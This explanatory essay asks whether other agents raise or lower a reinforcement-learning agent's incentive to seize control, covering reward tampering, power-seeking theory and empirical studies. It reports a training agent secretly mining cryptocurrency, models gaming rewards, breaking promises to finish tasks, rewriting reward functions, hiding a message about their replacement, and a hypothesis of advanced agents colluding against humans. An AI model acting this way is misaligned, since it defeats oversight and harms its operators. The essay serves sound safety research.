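# Do Other Agents Make a Learning Agent More or Less Likely to Seize Control of Its Environment?

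## What it means for an agent to control its environment directly

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The cycle then repeats. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward over time. Game-playing programs learn this way, and the language models that now write code and operate computers are trained partly this way.

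An agent controls its environment directly when it gains reward by taking control of the reward process, resources or outcomes instead of doing the task its designers intended. This may be possible because whatever produces the reward, whether a computer or a person filling in a rating form, is part of the world the agent can act on. Much of the theory considers a single agent, but real agents increasingly share their environment with others. Researchers disagree about whether the presence of other agents makes an agent more likely to seize control, less likely, or neither.

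The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value, one two steps away for 0.81, and one seven steps away for a little under half. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever therefore has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the agent, which matters because taking control usually means giving up some reward at the start for gains that arrive slowly.

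### Three forms of direct control

Reward tampering, which many researchers call wireheading, means interfering with the process that produces or reports an agent's reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides that process into a program that computes the reward, a mechanism that feeds the program information about the world, and sometimes a way for the user to update the program. An agent could tamper with any of these. The paper also distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would track the task. In its main example, an agent pushes objects around a grid, and its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. If the agent could rewrite that formula so that rocks counted in its favour, its observed reward would rise while the intended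 reward fell.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator in which an agent can directly change the reward it receives. In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the reward exists only as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and a large apple, behind a locked door, worth 10. An agent that learned from the reward it read off the blocks went straight to them, carried them away and ignored the apples, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than any apple did. But an agent that learned by imitating demonstrations left the blocks alone. A third agent chose each action by the advice value it read off a block at that moment. It gathered apples as intended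 until it came right up beside the block, which it then picked up.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective without achieving the intended one. Tampering is one kind of reward hacking, but an agent can also hack a reward mechanism that works exactly as built. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests language models in small grid games, including a boat race that rewards stepping onto arrow tiles around a circuit. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini stopped going round the circuit and repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow, without interfering with the score. In a tomato-watering game, the same model averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden, true score of 3.41. Çağatan and Zhao suspect that it exploited the channel through which it observes the garden, which would be much closer to tampering.

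Another form of direct control is gathering resources and options. Money, computing power, access rights and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so an agent may have reason to seek them whatever its task. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea with a measure called POWER, an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

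*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a case from the training of ROME, a software-writing agent built by the paper's Alibaba-affiliated team. The agent opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. No prompt had asked for either, and the tasks did not need them. Early one morning, the engineers received a burst of firewall alerts, which they took for a misconfiguration or an outside attack. The alerts kept returning, and the engineers checked the training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team then tightened restrictions on the agent and changed the training process, as Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

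An agent can also control the outcomes on which it is scored, without touching the counter or the resources. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The ratings are sincere, but the assistant has changed the user who gives them. Kumar and colleagues count this as tampering because the user is the source of the feedback. Whether it is tampering or control of outcomes therefore depends on whether the user is considered part of the reward process. A forecasting program is a clearer example of controlling outcomes. If it earns reward for accurate predictions and can influence the events it predicts, it may do best by making its own forecasts come true.

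### What would pay and what agents do

An agent has an incentive to take direct control of its environment if doing so would raise its expected reward, whether or not it acts on that incentive. Its tendency to take control is what it does after training, which researchers measure by counting how often it happens. People arguing about direct control easily confuse the two.

Much of the theory concerns incentives. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event when it can cause the event and doing so would raise its observed reward. They add that such goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to make use of them. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about optimal policies, the best that any agent could follow, and leave extending them to trained agents for future work. That is a large step, because training finds a policy that scored well in the situations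 it included, and an agent that never bumped into the blocks may never learn that moving them raises its reward.

You can't tell from a high score what an agent is pursuing, either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model pursuing its grader's approval and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, they took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 during its training, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. A late snapshot responded far more to these claims than an early one. The late snapshot broke an explicit promise in order to finish a task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when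 they described one that rewards honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closest to measuring both things at once. They gave ten language models seven office-style computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Incentives clearly mattered. When the experimenters blocked the official route, so that only the forbidden shortcut could finish the job, the models took it in 37 of 210 runs, up from 4 of 210. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless than if it was useful. Telling the models that the stakes were critical changed nothing. Even with the official route blocked, models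 avoided the shortcut in more than four-fifths of runs. The models also differed widely under identical incentives. Two of Google's Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced none.

Other measurements are similarly low. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, had seven models administer a Linux machine and found unprompted power-seeking in 0 to about 5% of tasks, depending on the model, although breaches such as gaming the task's specification were more pronounced. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. They found low base rates, and test settings too artificial to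 show much about real use. Because these low figures come from particular models in particular tests, they are poor grounds for expecting the same from stronger agents or from agents acting alongside others.

Two cases also show a tendency to take control without showing that an incentive lay behind it. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini exploited the game by hopping and earned an average observed reward of 9.43, less than the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by going round the circuit as intended. ROME's mining is similarly puzzling, because its training tasks rewarded code that passes tests, and mining coins doesn't help code pass tests.

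### What a second agent adds

The most obvious change when other agents are added is that they all share one environment. The standard model is the Markov game, which *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) describes as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a reward function for each agent that depends on the state and all the agents' actions. Each agent's return therefore depends on what the others do. If two agents need the same processors, for example, when one takes more, fewer are left for the other.

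The other agent has its own goals, which may give it a reason to compete for the reward counter, defend it, or ignore it. It also learns, so a move that earned a high reward last week may fail once the other agent has adapted. Each agent's environment therefore changes while the agent is still learning how it works. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the resulting failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that people wanted to compete may collude at a third party's expense. The paper argues that making each agent faithful to its own user is not enough to prevent these failures, because the users' interests may conflict.

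With several agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others are doing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) matches single-agent terms to those of game theory and replaces the single agent's optimum with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. For example, two firms may both pay for advertising that cancels out because neither gains by stopping alone, though both would gain by stopping together. The definition of an equilibrium describes the players' incentives, so it does not guarantee that learning agents will reach one.

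In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If that total is zero, the game is zero-sum. In the two-player version that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents, one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Suppose two agents split a payment of 10 each round. Any increase in one agent's share reduces the other's by the same amount, and subtracting 5 from both payoffs would make the game zero-sum without changing what either agent should do. The advertisers could both gain from a joint change of plan, but two players in a constant-sum game can't unless the extra money comes from outside the game.

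### An invented example

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step for doing its task and has a discount factor of 0.9, so the task is worth 10 in total. It can instead seize the reward counter, which reduces its reward by 3 once but gives it 1.5 per step from then on. Seizing the counter is therefore worth 1.5/(1 − 0.9) − 3 = 12. If the agent is alone, it gains 2 by seizing the counter, and the task goes undone.

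The extra 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total, so seizing is worthwhile if the agent gives up less than 5 in reward to do it. If it gives up 3, it needs nine steps of drawing to recover the loss, after discounting. A less patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.8, would do better to stick to the task, which is worth 5, because seizing is worth only 7.5 − 3 = 4.5. These calculations assume that the attempt always succeeds and that nobody ever takes the counter back. They show whether the agent has an incentive to seize, but not whether a trained agent would find the option and use it.

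A second agent could alter any of these numbers, and there are four main views about which way the balance then moves.

- Other agents change nothing basic: they are one more part of the environment, and a causal analysis of where the reward comes from finds the same opening for tampering as before.
- Other agents strengthen the drive for control, because resources and options that one agent leaves lying about may go to a rival.
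- Competition can remove the incentive, for instance when a scoring rule pays forecasters only for beating one another, so that steering the outcome wins no advantage.
- Trade and deterrence can outweigh the gain from seizing, since a willing partner makes honest work worth more and the threat of retaliation makes a grab cost more.

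## The view that other agents change nothing basic

A jammed lock and a human guard can both keep an agent away from its reward counter. On the view that other agents change nothing basic, the agent's choice depends on how often an attempt fails and how bad a failure would be, not on which of the two it faces. The guard is then just another part of the environment, and whatever researchers have proved about tampering by a lone agent still holds when other agents are present.

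### Folding the other agents into the environment

Take a Markov game with two agents, and suppose the other agent's policy never changes: in state s it takes action b with probability π(b | s). The rules of the game give T(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of moving to state s′ when our agent takes action a and the other takes b. Averaging over the other agent's actions gives a new rule:

T̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

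Averaging the rewards in the same way gives an expected reward for each state and action. The other agent no longer appears in the equations, which now describe a Markov decision process, the standard one-agent problem, in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. With several other agents, the average is taken over every combination of their actions.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* classifies this reduction as exact. The best policy in the reduced problem is the agent's best response, the policy that earns it the most reward against those particular agents. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) uses the same equivalence to show that a best response always exists. So the agent should treat a guard who stops one attempt in ten at random exactly as it would treat a lock that jams one time in ten.

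The reduction to a single-agent problem still works if the guard has a memory, as long as the memory is finite. Suppose the guard watches more closely after an attempt. Its behaviour then depends on the past, but adding "guard alert" or "guard relaxed" to the state accounts for this. If the agent can't see whether the guard is alert, it has to infer this from what it does see, which makes the single-agent problem harder.

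### The path from action to reward

The analysis of tampering by Everitt and colleagues is among the one-agent results that carry over. They draw an agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to one of its rewards.

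In the ordinary diagram, an action changes the state of the world and the state determines the reward. Everitt and colleagues add a circle for the reward function itself, the program that computes the reward, and let the agent's actions affect it. This opens a path from action to reward function to reward that bypasses the task. In their rocks-and-diamonds world, the observed reward becomes

reward = w₁ × (diamonds in goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in goal area)

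where each weight is either +1 or −1, and the agent can flip a weight by standing on a particular tile. The program starts out wrongly rewarding rocks, and a visit to the user's tile corrects it. An agent that maximizes observed reward does best by setting both weights to +1 and collecting rocks and diamonds alike.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive to tamper is possible. An agent that already received the maximum reward in every state would gain nothing by tampering, even with the path open. If there is no such path, the diagram rules the incentive out. This supports the view that other agents change nothing basic, because they could remove the incentive with certainty only by cutting every such path, and a guard who stops nine attempts in ten leaves the path in place.

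### Whether reward stands for the task or the signal

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a reason to expect a capable agent to find that path by itself. In its example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Every reward so far fits two hypotheses: that reward equals the number on the box, and that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis.

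No experiment could refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because reward reaches the agent only through the camera. An agent that follows the evidence therefore ends up maximizing what the camera sees. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter add that such an agent could always use more energy to protect the camera a little better from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference.

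The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen discusses in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The agent must form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human, and plan rationally when it is uncertain. It must not start with a strong bias towards the box hypothesis, and it must be able to test that hypothesis against the alternative without giving up much. Taking control must be possible. A sufficiently advanced agent must also be likely to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

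Some agents don't meet these conditions. For a program that has only played chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that scores simulated games, so Cohen expects the program never to consider the second theory seriously. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may decide the experiment isn't worth the reward it would lose.

The sixth assumption deals with other agents. Humans want energy to grow food, the agent wants it to guard the camera, and the humans lose. Cohen thinks this assumption is very safe. Even when deliberately leaning towards optimism, Cohen put only a 5% chance on its failing for even 1% of the agents in question. But the essay defines those agents as ones that could take over the world if they wanted to, and Cohen says the assumption amounts to little more than saying that the idea of such agents is coherent.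 Weaker opponents therefore make no difference, because the argument covers only agents strong enough to defeat them, but it gives no reason to think the same of opponents as strong as the agent.

In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers what would happen if people used advanced agents to guard an even more advanced one. The guards would have the same motive to secure their own rewards, so the stronger agent could offer them maximal reward forever in return for not interfering. Cohen expects two equally advanced agents to cooperate to secure both their rewards and leave humans out. This prediction about bargaining may be right, but it doesn't follow from the reduction, because each agent's policy now depends on the other's.

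### The odds of a blocked seizure

The invented agent from the introduction earns 10 by doing its task. Seizing the counter earns it 15 minus 3 for making the attempt, or 12. If other agents sometimes block the attempt, a blocked agent loses the 3 and earns nothing afterwards. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth 15p − 3 on average, which is more than 10 only when p is greater than 13/15, or about 0.87.

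A few guards are enough to bring the success rate below that. If each one independently stops 5% of attempts, two guards leave the agent with a success rate of about 0.90, so it should still try. A third lowers the rate to 0.857, so the agent should stick to its task.

But the threshold depends on the payoffs. If the counter gave a reward of 3 per step instead of 1.5, the agent would need only a 43% chance of success. If a blocked agent could go back to work, the condition would become 15p + 10(1 − p) − 3 > 10, and a 60% chance would be enough. In all of these cases, the agent would take the counter if it were sure to succeed. The other agents change its chance of success but not its motive, as the view predicts.

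### Where the reduction breaks down

The averaging works only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that they don't when several agents learn at the same time. Suppose the guard stops 5% of attempts at first. Seizing is then worth 0.95 × 15 − 3 = 11.25, and the agent learns to seize. If the guard has meanwhile learned to stop 30%, the same attempt is worth 7.5, so what the agent learned is out of date. The usual proof that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, will find the best policy no longer applies.

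The monograph gives an example in which two learning agents do badly even though they want the same thing. Each chooses A, B or C, and they share the payoff. They get 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. They lose 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and any other mismatch gives 0. While its partner is still choosing at random, an agent averages −3.33 from A, −4.67 from B and 1.33 from C. Both therefore settle on C and get 4, when they could have had 10. Their averages were correct for a partner choosing at random, but each partner stopped doing so as it learned.

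A defender of the view can reply that a learning rule is a fixed procedure with a memory, so the state can include whatever the guard has learned. Formally, this works if the guard's memory is finite. But the agent can then influence what the guard learns, for instance by behaving well until the guard relaxes, and manipulating other learners is a new route to control. And if the guard reasons about the agent in the same way, each has to predict the other's choice without having seen the experience it depends on.

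The more serious problem is that the reduction takes the other agents' policies as given. We can use it to find the best response to those policies, but not to predict which ones the agents will adopt. That prediction is most of what we want when rivals can anticipate a seizure or retaliate after one.

Other agents can also create a new motive. Everitt and colleagues describe designs meant to remove the incentive to tamper, in which the agent judges future states by its current reward function, not a later one. Rewriting the function then gains the agent nothing as measured by the current one. One variant also plans as if its current function will govern all its future actions, and it has no incentive to influence the function at all.

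However, the proof assumes that the reward function is private, meaning that it can't directly affect the rest of the world. That assumption fails if other agents can read the reward function. The agent may then want to rewrite it to convince them that it is inclined to cooperate. Even if the one-agent theorem still stands and only its assumption has failed, an agent that had no reason to tamper when alone now has one because others can read its reward function. I can't see how to reconcile that with the claim that other agents change nothing basic.

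### What language models do on their own

The arguments so far concern incentives, but training by reward need not produce an agent that thinks about reward at all. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal notion of it. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds by imagining an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. The agent has to use the score to work out what counts as success, so it has to pursue the score. This is persuasive for agents that must discover new goals as they go. Experiments are needed to find out how many trained models are like that, and tests on single models provide the baseline for judging the effect of adding other agents.

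Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin with a small theorem. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that one action, always available, earns a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that honest work earns at most r < 1. Manipulating is then better at every step by at least 1 − r, however patient the agent is. Patience mattered in the invented example only because seizing the counter reduced the agent's reward at first. If other agents blocked the manipulation some of the time, with no lasting penalty, so that it earned p on average, it would still be better whenever p was greater than r.

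They then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news in one sentence. In one version, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a control version, the model did not grade itself.

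On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when its own grades set the reward, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Its self-grades on summaries exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. The experiment shows that small models will learn to tamper when tampering takes a single step and training rewards it directly.

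Tampering is much rarer when it takes more initiative. Uuk and colleagues review a 2024 experiment that trained models on a series of tasks, each easier to game than the last. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, but in less than 1% of runs in the new setting. Retraining them not to game the earlier tasks didn't eliminate the behaviour.

Gaming a task without touching the reward process is far more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings where a model can score well in an unintended way. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty and the grading program checks only the answer's format. In another, a sales assistant can meet its quota only by logging invalid sales. In a third, an email assistant can hide a message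 recommending its replacement.

Every leading model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. This ranking of 2025 models is dated, but the comparison of training methods should stay relevant for longer. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks 32% to 170% more often than the version it was trained from. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere.

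More thinking time raised the rate slightly. Telling models not to use the specific exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. In the sales setting, this instruction brought the rate close to zero. Real users, however, would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

Training on exploits also seems to make models more responsive to whoever grades them. Højmark and colleagues applied their belief-changing method to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and to versions of it that others had trained to hack rewards. On average, the original model shifted 33 percentage points towards what the grader supposedly wanted, and the reward-hacking versions shifted 86.

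Agents can also tamper when tampering isn't their best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on agents that were not language models. They received reward for relieving an internal need, up to a fixed cap. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting checked, but the agents topped up the signal and left the task unsolved. A modest penalty for topping up was enough to return them to the task. A game-theoretic analysis of the agents' incentives would have predicted the wrong behaviour, with or without other agents.

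Some of these "single-agent" tests already include another agent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether a customer service model that was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation withheld it more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. GPT-4.1 played the customers and didn't learn from one conversation to the next, so the reduction applies to it exactly.

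Çağatan and Zhao tested four models in a gridworld where a supervisor is sometimes present and sometimes absent. All four took a forbidden shortcut either way, and GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.09 against a hidden score of 13.39. The models may have been indifferent to being watched, but the prompts told them nothing about the supervisor or the rewards, so they may not have known what the supervisor was there for.

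## The view that other agents strengthen the drive for control

An agent alone in its environment can put off seizing the reward counter because the counter will still be available later. If there is a rival, it may take the counter first. In the invented example from the introduction, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 did better by sticking to its task, worth 5, than by seizing the counter, worth 4.5. Suppose a rival will take the counter if the agent doesn't, leaving the agent only 0.5 per step for its work. The task is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5, so the agent should seize the counter first. The agent doesn't need to be sure that the rival will act. If the rival would take the counter with probability q, the task is worth 5 − 2.5q on average, so seizing the counter is better when q is above 0.2.

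Numbers that give this result are easy to invent. To show that the result is typical, defenders of the view must also establish that resources and options help with almost any goal, so that agents with unrelated goals still want the same things. Most of the formal work on that claim uses POWER.

### POWER for one agent

Turner and colleagues start from ignorance about what the agent wants. They take a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each reward function R, they work out V*(s, γ), the discounted total that the best policy for R earns from state s when the discount factor is γ. POWER is then

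POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into something like an average reward per step. Without this factor, the measure would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With n such states, all one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 for ten states. A second state adds less if the agent can use it only every other step. Even a very patient agent then has a POWER of only about 0.58.

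The theorems about seeking POWER rest on counting. Suppose a very patient agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the left room or in the right room. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways. The agent prefers to be switched off only in the two arrangements that give that state the highest reward, so two-thirds of the arrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the final states reachable through one choice include a relabelled copy of those reachable through the other. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. For example, in Pac-Man with the usual scoring removed, dying leads to one "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of ways to end up, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

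Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But their theorems cover only one agent, and they acknowledge that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why an agent that seeks POWER would take it from others. They cite experiments with a related measure, empowerment, which captures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. A game-playing agent built to minimize a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary, and agents built to maximize it were helpful. However, the designers of those experiments had chosen the human's empowerment as the target, while the conjecture is about agents that harm others as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

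### POWER for several agents

Adding a second agent makes POWER harder to define, because what an agent can achieve now depends on what the others do. Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), illustrate this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* with a team project. You can achieve almost anything if your teammates follow all your instructions, and almost nothing if they smash your laptop. Turner, who was also the lead author of the single-agent paper, first thought of measuring what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts. The two settled instead on measuring how well a player could do given the other players' strategies.

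Their setting is a Bayesian game. Each player first receives a type, which determines its goal. The players then choose their actions simultaneously, and each player's reward depends on its own type and on everyone's actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action for each type the player might have. Write σ for the whole set of strategies, and f(t, a, σ) for the reward that player i can expect if it has type t and takes action a while the others follow σ. Then

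POWER(i, σ) = the average over types t of [the maximum over actions a of f(t, a, σ)]

POWER therefore measures the reward a player would get from its best response to the other players, regardless of how it currently plays. A player that plays badly can still have high POWER if its opponents also play badly.

Now suppose that the game is constant-sum, and call the constant c. midco and TurnTrout prove that the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof is short:

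1. Take one player with one type. Its best action earns at least as much as its current strategy does, because the strategy earns an average over actions and an average can't exceed the maximum.
2. Averaging over types, each player's POWER is at least its expected reward.
3. Adding up the players, total POWER is at least total expected reward. That total is c, because the rewards add up to c in every outcome.
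4. The totals are equal only if no player could do better in step 1, so that every player is already making a best reply for each type it might have, which makes σ a Nash equilibrium.

The proof also shows that the excess over c is the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others kept theirs. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, either one could win easily by playing perfectly from now on, so both have the power to win, although only one can. Turner had expected the total to stay constant in such games however well anyone played, and at first he didn't believe the theorem.

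### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the sides match and loses 1 to the mismatcher if they don't, so the payoffs always add up to 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so there are no types to average over.

If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher can expect 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Its POWER is the larger of the two, |2q − 1|. Similarly, if the matcher shows heads with probability p, the mismatcher's POWER is |2p − 1|.

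| Matcher's play | Mismatcher's play | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads half the time | Always heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the matcher starts to randomize, the mismatcher's POWER falls to 0 because it can't exploit an unpredictable opponent, while the matcher's own POWER stays at 1. The total reaches the constant only when both players randomize evenly, which is the game's only equilibrium.

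midco and TurnTrout conclude that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. That is right for play that approaches equilibrium, but a single improvement need not reduce the total. Suppose both players always show heads and the mismatcher switches to always showing tails. It goes from losing every round to winning every round, which is the best it can do. But always showing tails is just as predictable as always showing heads, so the total is still 2.

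In the discussion under midco and TurnTrout's post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a measure on which everyone has more power the worse everyone plays must be missing something, and suggested a measure of "useful power" that would track each player's share of the total. Turner replied that better play leaves fewer mistakes to exploit, and that the result shows something real that intuition gets wrong. The table suggests that both have a point. The extra 2 in the top row is real in the sense that either player could win by changing its play, but the two could never collect it together, because the payoffs add up to 0 in every row. Better play therefore reduces the opportunities to exploit mistakes without changing the total to be shared.

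### From scarcity to seizure

The equality is the part of the theorem that best supports the view. If skilled players always end up at an equilibrium, and the total there is fixed, whatever raises one player's POWER must lower someone else's. Suppose the two agents that split a payment of 10 each round could take an unclaimed lever that changes the split from 5–5 to 7–3 in favour of whoever holds it. If the other agent would not take the lever, holding it is worth 2 a round. If the other agent would otherwise take it, holding it means getting 7 instead of 3, so it is worth 4 a round, twice as much.

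This example goes further than the theorem, which covers a single simultaneous choice, with no earlier move in which an agent could grab anything. midco and TurnTrout hoped to extend the theorem to games that unfold over time. They also left out the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has fewer options but wins, because the other driver now has to swerve. A measure that treats the other driver's strategy as fixed can't explain that advantage.

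A bigger limitation is that the result covers only constant-sum games. midco and TurnTrout suspected that POWER is scarce in other games too, but offered this only as a conjecture. In the three-choice game from the previous section, where two agents share every payoff, both can gain POWER together. When both choose C, each has a POWER of 4, because neither can do better alone. When both choose A, each has a POWER of 10. Both situations are equilibria. The game is also a counterexample to another of their suspicions, that players with identical rewards always have as much POWER in total as they would if everyone else did exactly what they wanted. At the C equilibrium their total is 8, but it could be 20.

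Most real conflicts over resources fall in between. Two agents that need the same processors are playing something close to a constant-sum game if the supply is fixed and each cares only about its own share. This is less true if they can buy more processors, or if one agent's work is useful to the other. The lever argument is then weaker, because a lever that the rival controls might do the agent little harm or even some good.

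### A human and an AI on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) used simulations to study what happens to POWER when agents' goals are unrelated instead of directly opposed. (The second name is Simon Suo's forum name.) This was the last part of a series of simulations in which a "human" and an "AI" move around a small grid.

The human first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions while the AI moves at random. The experimenters then freeze the human's policies, and the AI learns its own best policy against each one. The idea is that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people do that their policies would barely change while it learned. Finally, the experimenters calculate each agent's POWER for every combination of positions and measure the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means that the two agents benefit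 from the same positions, and a negative correlation means that what is good for one tends to be bad for the other.

Two agents on a three-by-three grid can occupy 81 combinations of positions. When the agents had identical goals, the correlation between their POWER across these positions was 1. The human then had slightly more POWER with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI could use the central position better on behalf of both. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was stuck in a corner. The experimenters then varied how often the agents received the same reward function. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2.

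The agents came into conflict because their reward functions assign a random reward to each combination of positions. They could pass through each other on this grid, so neither could block the other's way, but whenever the AI moved, the human faced a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own position, neither agent's position would have affected the other's POWER, and the correlation over the 81 combinations would have been exactly zero. "Unrelated goals" here means that each agent cares about where the other one is, in ways that have nothing to do with what the other wants.

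Harris and simonsdsuo then moved the agents to a maze of 31 cells and tested how banning them from sharing a cell, so that they could block each other, affected the conflict between them. For short-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.1, the correlation was −0.54 without the ban and −0.45 with it. The ban reduced the conflict because both agents lost options when they stood next to each other, which gave them a common interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents, with a discount factor of 0.99, the ban increased the conflict, and the correlation went from −0.32 to −0.45. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and the AI's POWER was highest when it was close enough to the corridor's mouth to trap the human inside. The option of trapping the human began to affect the results rather suddenly, at some discount factor above 0.9.

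The corridor illustrates how control over another agent can be useful for many goals at once, but it does not show that far-sighted agents are more competitive in general. Without blocking, the far-sighted pair was less at odds than the short-sighted pair, and with blocking, the two pairs were equally at odds.

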